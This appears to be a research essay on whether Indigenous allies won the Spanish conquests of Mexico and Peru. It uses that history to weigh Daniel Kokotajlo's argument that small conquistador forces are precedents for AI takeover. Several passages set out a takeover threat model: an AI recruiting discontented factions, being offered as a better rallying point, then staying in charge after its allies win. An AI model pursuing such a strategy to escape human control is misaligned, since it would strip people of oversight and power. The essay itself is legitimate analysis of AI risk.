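# Did Indigenous allies win the Spanish conquests? An objection to Kokotajlo's conquistador precedents for AI takeover

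## What did Kokotajlo argue, and how do the Indigenous allies challenge it?

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century show how a small force with modest advantages can take over a large region. His third case was the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean under Afonso de Albuquerque. This report calls the three cases the conquistador precedents. Kokotajlo, who wrote the post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, concluded that an AI might take over the world without godlike powers. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over human affairs that people cannot take back.

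Most of the soldiers who fought against the Aztec and Inca empires were Indigenous, and they had their own quarrels with those empires, some of which long predated the Spaniards' arrival. The allies objection is that perhaps the empires fell to their neighbours and subjects, with the Spaniards as junior partners. Kokotajlo's recruitment reply is that a small force takes power by winning over local factions, and that an AI might do the same.

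### The three conquests

The Aztec Empire was a tribute empire of several million people. Tenochtitlan, the island city of the Mexica, led it together with two neighbouring cities, Texcoco and Tlacopan. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, against the orders of his superiors. He marched inland, fighting some peoples and allying with others, and took the emperor hostage in Tenochtitlan. In the summer of 1520 the city's people rose up and drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses. The Spaniards recovered in Tlaxcala, an independent state at war with the Aztec Empire and the most important of Cortés's allies. In 1521 they came back with a far larger army and took the city.

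The Inca Empire, in the Andes, was bigger still. Francisco Pizarro reached it in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. Pizarro got a meeting by promising peace, ambushed Atahualpa's retinue, held him captive for months and then killed him. With help from some of the Inca generals, the Spaniards took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through Inca figureheads. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards did not gain full control until 1572.

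In 1506 Afonso helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade, and shut everyone else out. According to Kokotajlo, he had done this by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, though with more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro had. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo relies on this case because neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. But Afonso gained allies by exploiting local conflicts, and Kokotajlo himself calls those allies crucial to Afonso's success. The case is therefore a good reply to someone who thinks smallpox explains everything, but not to someone who credits the allies.

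### The argument of February 2020

Kokotajlo was arguing against the view, as he summarized it, that one entity can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined. In a comment under the post, he attributed this view to Katja Grace, who had read his draft, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others. On this view, an AI would have to start with the resources of a major state or outgrow everyone else for a while. Outgrowing everyone would require an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) confined to one place, and the people he was answering expected such progress to be spread fairly broadly. In 2021 he called a version of this view "The China Argument". It holds that because China is far more capable than any one person and still cannot take over the world, an AI would have to surpass the most powerful human by an enormous margin.

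The conquistadors are his counterexample. Cortés landed with about a thousandth of the troops of Tenochtitlan, never mind its vassals. From the three cases Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world, and quickly, despite four handicaps:

1. It has only a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power.
2. Its technology and its diplomatic and strategic cunning are better than its opponents', but not by much.
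3. It knows very little about the place when it starts.
4. It is disunited.

The last of these astonished him. Cortés had to defeat an army that came to arrest him, Pizarro fought a civil war against fellow conquistadors while conquering Peru, and Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival. Applied to AI, the list suggests that better software for drones, cyberwarfare, intelligence analysis and persuasion might be enough for a takeover, without swarms of self-replicating nanobots. This might be true even for a system that knew little about the world at first and was competing with other AIs. Kokotajlo hedged all this. He is not a historian, he had read only Wikipedia pages, and he wrote that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

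Kokotajlo gives two causes for the conquistadors' victories, and the first is technology. He uses a thought experiment to argue that technology alone cannot explain them. Suppose Cortés had given 500 local warriors all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly, and left. Kokotajlo doubts they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He grants that an exceptional commander might have managed it with them, but thinks it would be too much of a coincidence for one small corner of Europe to produce three such commanders in one generation.

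Kokotajlo concludes that something else must have made the difference. He guesses, as a non-expert, that it was strategic and diplomatic cunning. In his account, the conquistadors knew how to win allies, which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate. They had learned this from experience. The Portuguese had spent about a century taking ports and building forts along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

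The outcome of the thought experiment depends on whose warriors they are. Five hundred Tlaxcalans with steel and horses would have had the support of a whole state from the first day, while 500 men from a small coastal town would have had no support. Kokotajlo also held his answer tentatively. One reader quoted a military historian who thought that horses, steel, ocean-going ships, disciplined formations or disease would each have given an Old World army a probably overwhelming advantage. Kokotajlo replied that technology was the main factor, and that he could perhaps be convinced that the 500 locals would have done as well as Cortés.

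### The allies objection

Set out as an argument, the objection has two premises and two steps:

1. A conquest is a precedent for a small force winning only if the small force did most of what won it.
2. In Mexico and Peru, Indigenous armies did most of the fighting, and Indigenous conflicts gave them their reasons to fight.
3. So Indigenous armies and conflicts, more than the Spaniards, brought down the two empires.
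4. So the conquests of Mexico and Peru do not show a small force winning. They show a large coalition winning, with a small force inside it.

Dominik Lukeš, who writes the blog *Metaphor Hacker*, was the reader who pressed this objection hardest. His answer to how the conquistadors managed to conquer such places was "They didn't." He argued that Cortés and Pizarro destroyed two young and very unpopular empires by relying on local allies, and then never had anything like the control that Germany had over occupied Poland or France. The Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, whose lands were already fragmented and so had no single centre to capture. Lukeš pointed Kokotajlo to a reading list he had published the year before for people who draw lessons from history, *So you think you have a historical analogy?* (2019). It includes the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish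 Conquest*. In his note on the book, Lukeš says that the invaders depended completely on local alliances and that their technology was close to irrelevant.

The list also includes a book by the political scientist Jason Sharman, who writes that small bands of European adventurers and chartered companies "relied on the cultivation of local allies". This supports the objection, because it means the Europeans did not win alone. But the Europeans cultivated those allies, perhaps skillfully, which is close to what Kokotajlo means by cunning.

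Kokotajlo did not accept "They didn't". He answered that if the Spaniards did not conquer the Aztecs, then Alexander did not conquer Persia. He also gave a more useful test, the "window of opportunity". A people has been conquered, in the sense that matters for AI, once it has no realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. This seems right as a reply to the point about weak control, since a slow and patchy occupation can still be irreversible. But it does not address premise 2, because a people can lose its last realistic chance no matter who did the fighting.

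A separate and more popular objection concerned disease. In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases did far more than technology or strategy to destroy the American empires, and he cited estimates that smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even a 90 percent loss would barely change his conclusion, because a small force would still have taken over a region 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000 times. Barnett replied that a society that loses nine people in ten does not keep a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. After reading Charles Mann's *1493*, Kokotajlo added that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had fled the city, and that it also struck Cortés's native allies.

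The 90 percent argument does not answer the allies objection. Kokotajlo can allow for heavy losses to disease on the losing side because the Spaniards were so few, but counting the allies makes the winning side much larger. By the figures in his own summary, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The two armies were therefore roughly the same size, and the ratio of 10,000 to one no longer holds. Kokotajlo's argument about smallpox also supports the objection, since one of his reasons for thinking that disease mattered little was that 200,000 native warriors fought on Cortés's side in the final siege.

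### The recruitment reply

Kokotajlo first gave his reply in a comment of 8 March 2020, during the argument with Barnett. He wrote that Cortés and Pizarro succeeded because they could find local factions willing to join them in overthrowing the main power. He thought the size of the population was not very relevant, since with or without disease it was several orders of magnitude greater than the Spanish force. He also argued that factions willing to side with an outsider are common, because ordinary civil wars, unrest and wars between great powers all produce them. Elsewhere in the exchange he wrote that more warriors would have been alive without an epidemic, but that roughly half of the extra ones would have fought for the conquistadors.

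Kokotajlo thought the allies joined the Spanish because they saw a representative of a powerful faraway empire, with technology they could use, and a chance to turn on an oppressor. He said he would concede to Barnett if the history books showed instead that disease had made people desperate enough to listen.

By June he had turned this into a general account of conquest. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a five-minute talk with questions, called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror does this partly by winning battles and partly by being a better Schelling point than the rival claimants, that is, the leader whom people settle on because each expects the others to. There is no need to beat everyone at once. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and rivals can become allies after a fight or without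 one. When a listener doubted that conquered people could be turned into soldiers so fast, Kokotajlo said that Cortés's army was 98 percent native allies while he was still fighting the Aztecs, and that he sent native armies against neighbouring empires straight afterwards. (At the siege, on the figures above, the share was nearer 99 percent.)

In reply, Kokotajlo accepts premise 2 and rejects premise 1. He agrees that the allies did most of the fighting, but counts the Spaniards' ability to recruit them as part of the Spaniards' power. This is a reasonable view of power, since we credit a general with winning a battle even though the soldiers did the fighting. But a general commands the soldiers, while an ally may have plans of its own.

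Another participant in the discussion made nearly this point, writing that the people of Mexico were divided into hostile groups already looking for allies against each other, and especially against whoever was strongest. A listener took this to mean that conquering one area does not help much with conquering the next, because a newcomer finds local support in the early stages of a war. The participant disagreed in part, since local support outlasted the war and the Tlaxcalans enjoyed a favoured status under Spanish rule. Even so, this account has different implications from Kokotajlo's, in which a small force grows because its success attracts more allies. Here, a coalition is already waiting to form when the small force happens to arrive.

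Reading more history did not change Kokotajlo's mind. Before starting, he posted predictions with probabilities, and afterwards he scored them. He had put 80 percent on concluding that Cortés had a better than one in ten chance of succeeding without disease, and he did conclude that. He had put 90 percent on Pizarro having modelled his strategy on Cortés's, and found that Pizarro had even interviewed Cortés. But he marked as "Unclear" the prediction closest to the recruitment reply, that the Aztecs had suffered from a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning (65 percent). He wrote that they had made mistakes, but that it was hard to say how unreasonable their decisions had been. His test therefore left diplomatic cunning, one of his two causes, unconfirmed for Mexico. He registered no prediction about how much the allies contributed or who had approached whom.

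Kokotajlo's reading hardly tested the modern form of the allies objection, which comes from the New Conquest History, scholarship that since the 1990s has retold the conquests from Indigenous-language and archival sources. For Mexico and Peru he relied mainly on *The Conquest of Mexico and The Conquest of Peru*, some 1,400 pages by the nineteenth-century historian William H. Prescott. Lukeš warned him that Prescott lacked much of the documentary material now available, and recommended Restall as an easy place to start. Kokotajlo said that *Seven Myths* was definitely worth reading, but after looking through the reading list he also called its books "arguably more tendentious" than Prescott's. When somebody later asked which three "giant history books" he had read, he named Prescott, *1493*, and a book about the Portuguese whose title he had forgotten, and also mentioned *1491* and *1492*.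 He did not name Restall or Sharman, and there is no sign that he read either.

After the argument about disease, Kokotajlo had added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." The reading led him to withdraw it and declare his original claims correct. In a 2021 review of his own post, he endorsed the post again and judged the disease critique "pretty wrong", but did not discuss the allies. Dropping the caveat is a little awkward for him because the recruitment reply needs a similar condition. Takeover by recruiting factions that want the ruling power gone works only where such factions exist. Kokotajlo could reply that they exist nearly everywhere, and he may be right, but three conquests cannot establish such a general claim about politics.

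### Four questions for the reply

The strength of this precedent depends on whether the Spaniards were necessary. If Tlaxcala and its partners would have defeated Tenochtitlan sooner or later without them, we can learn little about small forces from the fall of the Aztec Empire. If the coalition could form only around the Spaniards, or could win only with what they brought, then a few hundred people did make the difference. After his reading, Kokotajlo thought the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around the city might have been necessary.

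In the original post, Kokotajlo asked why no ambitious local ruler had come out on top by exploiting the conquistadors' divisions and allying with some of them against the others. He attributed this partly to cunning and "mostly other things". But the allies may have been using the Spaniards against Tenochtitlan all along. In a review of Restall's later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra writes that every existing account assumes Cortés led the conquest of Mexico, and that the book is a blow to them all. If Cortés was not leading, it is hard to attribute the outcome to his cunning.

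The precedents may be strongest on how the Spaniards ended up in command, since their allies in 1521 presumably did not want Spanish rule. In Kokotajlo's summary, the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke the treaties they had signed. Kokotajlo wondered whether disease had made this possible, but was not sure. All three conquistadors also gained from claiming, sometimes falsely, to speak for a powerful kingdom that would soon send more men. If ships and settlers from Spain determined who ruled afterwards, the force that took control was no longer small.

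Kokotajlo imagined people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers. For that to happen, an AI would need factions willing to deal with it, something to offer that they wanted badly enough, and a way to stay in charge once its allies had won.

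## Who defeated the Aztec Empire?

Historians knew about Cortés's Indigenous allies long before the New Conquest History. Prescott wrote in 1843 that Indians had, in a way, conquered the Indian empire themselves, under the direction of European sagacity and knowledge (Sullivan 2024, *Apoyo de indígenas foráneos en la conquista española de Yucatán*). Kokotajlo therefore read about the allies in the book he relied on most, and his reply about recruitment is close to Prescott's view. The newer historians mainly dispute who directed whom.

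In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) traces the movement back to James Lockhart, a historian who began working on alphabetic texts in Indigenous languages in the 1970s. The scholars who took up these sources in the 1990s looked well beyond the centres of the two big empires, and they also read painted cloths, maps and petitions to the Spanish Crown. Anyone who wanted a pension, an office or relief from tribute for his part in a conquest had to send in a "proof of merit", and both Spaniards and Indigenous nobles and town councils did so. Petitioners had good reason to boast, as did Cortés in his letters to the king. Much of historians' work on this war is comparing rival claims for credit.

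### Restall's myths and Restall's causes

Four of the myths that Restall disputes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) matter here. One is the myth of exceptional men, the belief that a few brilliant leaders brought about the conquest. Restall answers that Cortés was following routines. Spaniards had looked for local allies and seized local rulers wherever they went since their first years in the Caribbean. This damages Kokotajlo's argument less than it might seem, because he also thought that experience explained the conquistadors' success better than genius did. If anything, a method that ordinary adventurers could copy is a better precedent than one that required an exceptional leader.

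The myth of the white conquistador leaves out the Africans, free and enslaved, and the far more numerous Indigenous people who fought on the invaders' side. The myth of completion is that the conquest was finished within a few years. Conquistadors held contracts from the Crown and had to show results, so they announced victories early, but the fighting and bargaining went on for generations. The myth of superiority is that the Spanish won because their civilisation was better. Restall thinks the idea that weapons explain everything is a modern version of this myth.

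But he does not dismiss weapons. SuperSummary's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, a study guide to the book, lists his five causes:

1. Epidemic disease.
2. Disunity: people identified with their own city-state and owed the Mexica no loyalty.
3. Spanish weapons, above all the steel sword.
4. The circumstances of the fighting: the defenders had homes and families to protect, while the Spaniards had only their lives to lose.
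5. A wider age of expansion, in which empires were growing in Africa and the Americas as well as in Europe.

The first three factors matter most. Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) quotes a passage in which Restall writes that the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. He gives little weight to guns, which were few, slow and useless once the powder was damp. He gives more to the steel sword, which was longer and less brittle than the obsidian weapons of Mexico. A Spaniard could fight with one for hours, kill many opponents and come away with light wounds. In Restall's account, steel let the Spaniards "hold out long enough for native allies to save them", while the next epidemic disrupted the defence.

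So Lukeš went too far in concluding from Restall's book that Spanish technology was nearly irrelevant. According to Restall, the small Spanish force brought something the coalition needed, but this kept the Spaniards alive while other people went on to win the war.

Some readers think even this gives the Spaniards too little credit. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), a review for Times Higher Education, the art historian Samuel Edgerton argues that Restall underrates the mounted lancers, whom the defenders could not effectively counter, and the fighting quality of men who had grown up riding. Edgerton also thinks some of the myths Restall attacks are straw men. He has a point about horses, which Kokotajlo, after reading Prescott, ranked first among the Spaniards' technologies. But neither man gives a reason to think a few dozen horsemen could have taken Tenochtitlan by themselves.

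### The Indigenous conquistadors

*Indian Conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk, 2007) collects research on who these allies were. In the opening chapter, Oudijk and Restall write that no historian today would deny Tlaxcala's part in the siege of Tenochtitlan. They say readers still underestimate how many other peoples fought, how long they fought, and how much else they did. Indigenous guides, spies, interpreters, porters and cooks kept the campaigns going. *Review of Indian Conquistadors* (Gallup-Diaz, 2010) adds that the Spaniards moved out from Tenochtitlan along existing Indigenous routes of trade and conquest.

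Some allies ran their own campaigns. In 1584 a lord of Tepexi, in what is now the state of Puebla, asked for exemption from tribute because of what his grandfather Matzatzin had done. He said that Cortés had given Matzatzin a lance, a sword and the title of captain, and that Matzatzin had gone south and conquered as many as twenty towns before Tenochtitlan fell. About thirty witnesses supported his account. If it is roughly true, it is hard to call Matzatzin an auxiliary, because he was fighting a separate war under a Spanish title.

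The Spanish depended on the same Indigenous allies in the wars after 1521. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, invaded Guatemala in 1524. He did not mention Indigenous troops in his first letter to Cortés about the campaign, and in his second he revealed, in parentheses, that he had 250 Spaniards and "about five or six thousand friendly Indians". His brother Jorge brought a similar number of allies in 1527. On one expedition to San Salvador, which lasted about a hundred days, 300 Indigenous soldiers set out and 140 returned. *Memories of Conquest* (Matthew, 2012) follows the Nahua, Zapotec and Mixtec conquistadors who settled permanently at Ciudad Vieja in Guatemala, and their descendants.

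These people called themselves conquerors. The town of Quauhquechollan, south-east of the Aztec capital, recorded its part in the Guatemalan war on a painted cloth, the Lienzo de Quauhquechollan. Florine Asselbergs, who studied this and other cloths for *Indian Conquistadors*, found that the painters showed the alliance with the Spaniards the same way older paintings had shown conquests from before the Spaniards came. She concluded that such paintings helped the towns see themselves as "conquerors and victors rather than victims". The paintings are good evidence of how the allies saw the war, or at least of how they wanted others to see it, but weaker evidence of who made the decisions in the field.

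### The war of 1519–1521

Almost from the start, Cortés had more Indigenous soldiers than Spanish ones. At Cempoala, a city near the coast that resented Aztec rule, he had 2,000 of them, about five for each Spaniard. Oudijk and Restall also give a much larger figure for the city's contribution, at least 8,000 men and perhaps twice that, because Cempoala supplied forty captains and a captain usually led either 200 or 400 men.

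The expedition entered Tlaxcala in early September 1519. *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021), an archaeologist's account of the encounter, describes battles at Tecoac and Tzompantepec, first with the Otomi who guarded Tlaxcala's northern frontier and then with the main Tlaxcalan army. The Tlaxcalans offered an alliance only after this fighting. Later paintings give different versions of what happened. Those in the *Historia de Tlaxcala*, a history its compiler took to Spain to present to the king, show local people greeting Cortés with turkeys and other food. The Otomi's own map shows bearded horsemen cutting off heads. When the *Historia* was made, the Tlaxcalans were trying to win privileges from Spain, and a reputation for loyalty from the first day helped their case.

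Tlaxcala was an independent state that had resisted incorporation into the Aztec Empire for decades, and it joined Cortés about nine months before his flight from Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo mistakenly describes it as a city that "was thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs" and places the alliance after the flight. This exaggerates Cortés's achievement by making him appear to have talked a nervous subject city into revolt when he was at his weakest. The ally he had gained had an experienced army and was already at war with the Aztecs.

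The allies marched from Tlaxcala to Cholula, a neighbouring city then friendly to the Mexica. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a Spanish soldier, wrote in his memoir of the war that the Tlaxcalan ruler Xicotencatl insisted on sending 10,000 men. The Spaniards and Tlaxcalans killed thousands of Cholula's people. In November they entered Tenochtitlan, where the Mexica ruler, Moctezuma, received them.

Kokotajlo thinks Cortés could have won without smallpox, partly because Cortés had "ruled all Mexico for several months" before the disease arrived. That claim comes from Cortés himself, by way of Prescott. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), Restall argues that Moctezuma never surrendered and went on governing for most of the Spaniards' stay, and that Cortés invented the surrender afterwards. Cortés had a motive to invent it. He was acting against orders, and if Moctezuma had handed over his empire,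 then the Mexica who later fought the Spaniards were rebels and the war against them was lawful.

There is too little independent evidence to settle how much control Cortés had. The claim that he was in control relies heavily on his own account, so it deserves little weight. Even by that account, his rule collapsed within months. In late June 1520 the Spaniards fled the city at night with heavy losses.

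While they were recovering in Tlaxcala, smallpox reached central Mexico. It killed Moctezuma's successor before the end of the year. Then Texcoco, one of the empire's three leading cities, changed sides. A prince named Ixtlilxochitl had been fighting his brothers for its throne since before Cortés landed, and the Mexica had backed one of those brothers. When the allied army arrived at the end of 1520, Texcoco's ruler fled to Tenochtitlan and Ixtlilxochitl's party joined the attackers. The Spaniards now had a base on the lakeshore. According to Penn State University Press, they planned to attack by boat and along the three causeways that joined Tenochtitlan to the mainland. The siege began in May 1521 and the city fell in August.

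Nobody knows how many people fought in the conquest of the Aztec Empire. Oudijk and Restall put the force at about 500 Spaniards and at least 24,000 Indigenous allies, and they mention references to as many as 40,000 allies in a single campaign against Iztapalapa, a city on the lake. Petitioners from Xochimilco claimed 12,000 men for their city alone. Kokotajlo's range for the allies, 80,000 to 200,000, is far higher. Spanish writers often left the allies out, and Indigenous petitioners had reason to exaggerate. One document from Xochimilco gives a figure of 2,500 men for the campaigns in Guatemala and Honduras, while a letter from the city's authorities gives just over 1,100 for those two places and two other provinces combined.

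On any of these estimates, the Spaniards made up no more than about 2 percent of the attacking army. But the highest estimate of the number of allies is about eight times the lowest. With 200,000 allies, the attackers may well have outnumbered the defenders, and their victory is not very surprising. With 24,000, they faced a city that by Kokotajlo's figures had at least 80,000 warriors, so the boats, steel, hunger and smallpox must have mattered a great deal. The low estimates therefore support the conquistador precedents better than the high ones, though they come from historians sympathetic to the allies.

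### Why Tlaxcala had not won alone

Tlaxcala had held out against the empire for decades but had never come close to taking Tenochtitlan. The empire surrounded Tlaxcala, cut off much of its trade and could draw on many more people. Tenochtitlan was also on an island, and the Mexica controlled the surrounding lake with their canoes.

Ross Hassig, an anthropologist who studies Aztec warfare, argues that the Spaniards were most useful as shock troops. A small group with horses, crossbows and guns could break an enemy line, which local armies found very hard to do, and thousands of Tlaxcalans could then pour through the gap. On this view, neither army could have managed it alone. Thirteen brigantines, small sailing ships with cannons, took control of the lake from the Aztec canoes and let the besiegers cut off food. A Spanish shipwright designed them, but carpenters in Tlaxcala cut much of the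 timber, porters carried it over the mountains, and labourers at Texcoco dug the canal that brought the ships to the water.

The Spaniards also gave the empire's enemies and discontented subjects a rallying point. Many people who never joined the coalition stayed at home. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a history textbook, calls them "passive allies" because their absence kept the Mexica from using their full numbers.

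The Spaniards, then, seem to have been necessary for the fall of Tenochtitlan in 1521. Tlaxcala might have brought the city down eventually, but nothing in the decades before 1519 suggests that it was about to. This supports Kokotajlo against the strongest version of the allies objection, which holds that the Spaniards contributed very little. But one of the things they brought was smallpox, which took no skill. It killed a Mexica ruler and a large part of his people just before the siege. Restall quotes the historian Inga Clendinnen's judgement that the war was "a close-run thing", and people on both sides seem to have thought so at the time.

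### Who was using whom

Cortés claimed the Tlaxcalan alliance as his own idea, and many later historians believed him. In Hassig's account, however, the Tlaxcalans tested the Spaniards in battle, saw what such troops could do to the Mexica, and decided to use them. The Mexican historian Federico Navarrete argues that Indigenous conquistadors conquered Mexico. Restall has moved toward this view. Dyck reports that Restall, in the afterword to the 2021 edition of his book, regrets the phrase "native allies" because local leaders often made the alliances.

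The order of events mostly supports Hassig. In September 1519 the Tlaxcalans had the larger army and could choose whether to keep fighting. Their choice was even freer in July 1520, when the survivors of the flight reached them wounded and exhausted. The Tlaxcalans could have killed them, but it was in their interest not to. Spaniards routinely looked for enemies of the local power, and Cortés plainly hoped to find some, so he was not a dupe. Until August 1521, each side was knowingly using the other.

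Fernando Cervantes, in a 2021 history of the conquistadors, still maintains that they transformed Europe's idea of the world "more or less through their own agency". Dyck finds this hard to accept because so many allies, porters and slaves made that transformation possible. On the war in Mexico, Dyck's argument is stronger. The diplomatic cunning that Kokotajlo guessed at may have been real, but it isn't needed to explain the events, since even a commander of average skill would have been worth recruiting if he had steel and horses.

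### Where the method failed

Kokotajlo wrote that "it's not like the conquistadors had many failed attempts and a few successes", but Restall says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. His examples include early campaigns in the northern mountains of Oaxaca and a journey into Amazonia. Pedro de Alvarado, who already had experience in Mexico and Guatemala, led an army through snow in Ecuador in 1534 and conquered nothing.

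Yucatán is the most instructive case, because the Spaniards tried to conquer it three times. Francisco de Montejo, who had served under Cortés and seen how he worked, landed there in October 1527 with up to 275 men and 50 horses, half as many men as Cortés had and nearly four times as many horses. Sullivan describes how disease, hunger and Maya attacks wore the Spaniards down until Montejo withdrew the last of them in 1529. On the second attempt they founded a town in the ruins of Chichén Itzá, but a Maya siege forced them out, and by early 1535 they had left the whole peninsula. Montejo had found no ally like Tlaxcala. The Maya of Yucatán had no empire for their neighbours to resent, and Restall describes the Montejos searching desperately for a rivalry to exploit and settling for unreliable alliances with local noble families.

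The third invasion began in 1541 and brought most of Yucatán under Spanish control within a few years. By then the Spaniards had up to three times as many men as before, most of them experienced settlers, with better supply lines. They put more effort into recruiting local Maya, and disease had weakened the resistance. John Chuchiak argued in *Indian Conquistadors* that the invasion succeeded because of thousands of Indigenous troops from outside Yucatán. Sullivan rechecked Chuchiak's documents and found very little to support this. The clearest evidence is a set of petitions from the 1570s on behalf of 56 people, and the petitioners did not say how many allies there had been.

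Sullivan also questions revisionists' habit of explaining a Spaniard's silence about allies by his wish to take all the credit. Alvarado's first letter fits that explanation well, but Montejo openly told the Crown that he had raised 1,500 Indigenous men in Honduras, because it showed how capable he was. Sullivan accepts that allies were crucial at Tenochtitlan and calls most of the book sound, but he objects to assuming that every conquest worked the same way.

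This weakens Kokotajlo's argument from coincidence, since a few spectacular successes are less surprising when many expeditions set out. He can reply that he wrote only "occasionally", and it is still alarming if one small force in several could bring down an empire. But the failures show that a small force needed a large, organised enemy of the ruling power on its side. The Spaniards had such an ally in Mexico. Without one in Yucatán, they needed three invasions, many more men and about fifteen years.

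### Why Spain ended up ruling

In August 1521 the Spaniards numbered a few hundred and their armed allies tens of thousands. The Spaniards could not have held central Mexico if those allies had wanted them gone. Carballo probably has the best explanation of why the allies did not. In Mesoamerica a victorious city took tribute and recognition from its neighbours and mostly left their government, religion and trade alone. The Tlaxcalans had reason to expect something similar, with the Mexica gone and themselves near the top. But Spain was building an empire of direct control, and the Tlaxcalans, who had judged the Spaniards accurately as soldiers, had no experience of how they ruled.

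For a while their expectation was roughly right. The Spaniards left most local rulers in place and collected tribute through them. Tlaxcala kept considerable self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, and its warriors fought in Spanish campaigns from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. According to the historian Stefan Rinke, some Nahuatl-speaking peoples lived better for a time without their old masters. Allies who turned on the Spaniards did so separately. The Kaqchikel Maya, who had helped Alvarado in Guatemala, rose against him in the 1520s and again in 1533, and Nahua troops from central Mexico fought on the Spanish side there.

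Meanwhile, the balance of numbers shifted toward the Spaniards. Oudijk and Restall note that after 1521 Indigenous armies seldom reached the tens of thousands, because of war deaths and repeated epidemics. A royal decree of 1550 records a complaint from Azcapotzalco, a town near Tenochtitlan, that in twenty years it had gone from 10,000 or 12,000 tribute-paying households to no more than 800, partly because Montejo had taken people away for his wars and partly because of a great pestilence. Spaniards, by contrast, kept arriving. Even during the war, a force twice the size of Cortés's came to arrest him, and he absorbed its survivors.

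Kokotajlo's "window of opportunity" had closed for the Mexica by August 1521. It stayed open longer for the Tlaxcalans and the other victors, perhaps for decades, and closed gradually as their people died and more ships arrived. Some of the victors were slow to notice it closing. The Tlaxcalans who settled in the mountains of Oaxaca won privileges for serving the Spaniards and worked for generations to keep those privileges, but the colonial authorities eventually treated the settlers like any other Indians.

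## Did civil war and Andean allies bring down the Inca Empire?

In Peru, Pizarro found an empire that had just finished a civil war, but no equivalent of Tlaxcala. He captured the Inca ruler with almost no Andean help, but the Spaniards later needed a great deal of it to keep what they had taken.

### The war between Huáscar and Atahualpa

The emperor Huayna Capac died in the north of the empire between 1524 and 1528, and his chosen heir died at about the same time. Many historians blame smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. The chronicler Pedro Cieza de León wrote of a great smallpox epidemic, but Juan de Betanzos, who married into Atahualpa's family, described something more like leprosy. Robert McCaa, Aleta Nimlos and Teodoro Hampe Martínez argued in *Why Blame Smallpox?* (2004) that the case for smallpox is weak. If smallpox did kill the emperor, Europeans helped cause the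 civil war that followed, but Pizarro's skill had no part in it.

Two of Huayna Capac's sons fought over the succession. Huáscar held the capital, Cuzco, and had the support of much of its nobility. Atahualpa held the north, around Quito, with his father's veteran army and its generals. In 1532 those generals captured Huáscar, occupied Cuzco and killed many of his relatives.

Atahualpa also punished peoples who had sided against him. *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira, 2003) collects the early evidence on two of them, the Cañari of what is now southern Ecuador and the Chachapoya of north-eastern Peru. Both had fought hard against the Inca conquest, and both suffered again as Atahualpa advanced south. So the nobles of Cuzco wanted Atahualpa's army gone, while some subject peoples might have been glad to see the end of the Incas altogether.

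### Cajamarca

On 16 November 1532, Pizarro's 168 men hid around the main square of Cajamarca, a town in the northern highlands. Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby, but he brought only several thousand attendants to the meeting, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards charged out with horses and steel weapons, killed a great many of the attendants and captured Atahualpa. Pizarro had interpreters and some native servants, but no Andean army. There is no better example of what Kokotajlo describes in the conquest of either Mexico or Peru.

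People still obeyed Atahualpa's orders while he was a captive. He offered to fill a room with gold and silver in return for his freedom, and the treasure arrived over the following months. In March 1533, Pizarro's brother Hernando persuaded Atahualpa's general Chalcuchima to come to Cajamarca, where the Spaniards took him prisoner too. Atahualpa had Huáscar killed, presumably to stop the Spaniards from using Huáscar as a rival. The Spaniards executed Atahualpa in July despite the ransom.

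After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo counted three mistakes by the Incas: they let Pizarro through their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush and obeyed their emperor while Pizarro held him hostage. He thinks they would have avoided all three if they had known what had happened in Mexico. This is plausible, but the civil war also contributed to the mistakes. Atahualpa was in Cajamarca with his army because of the war, and he had little reason to fear 168 strangers when he had just beaten the other half of his empire. Once he was captured, his generals had no other ruler to turn to, since they had spent years fighting the only obvious alternative.

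The military historian John Guilmartin, in *The Cutting Edge* (1991), argued that horses and steel gave the Spaniards a decisive advantage in battle. The march to Cuzco supports him, since small groups of horsemen repeatedly beat Atahualpa's veterans on open ground. Inca clubs and slings seldom killed a man in armour. But the Incas adapted quickly. They dug pits for the horses, flooded fields and chose ground that riders could not reach. They later destroyed whole columns of Spaniards in the mountain gorges.

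### The road to Cuzco

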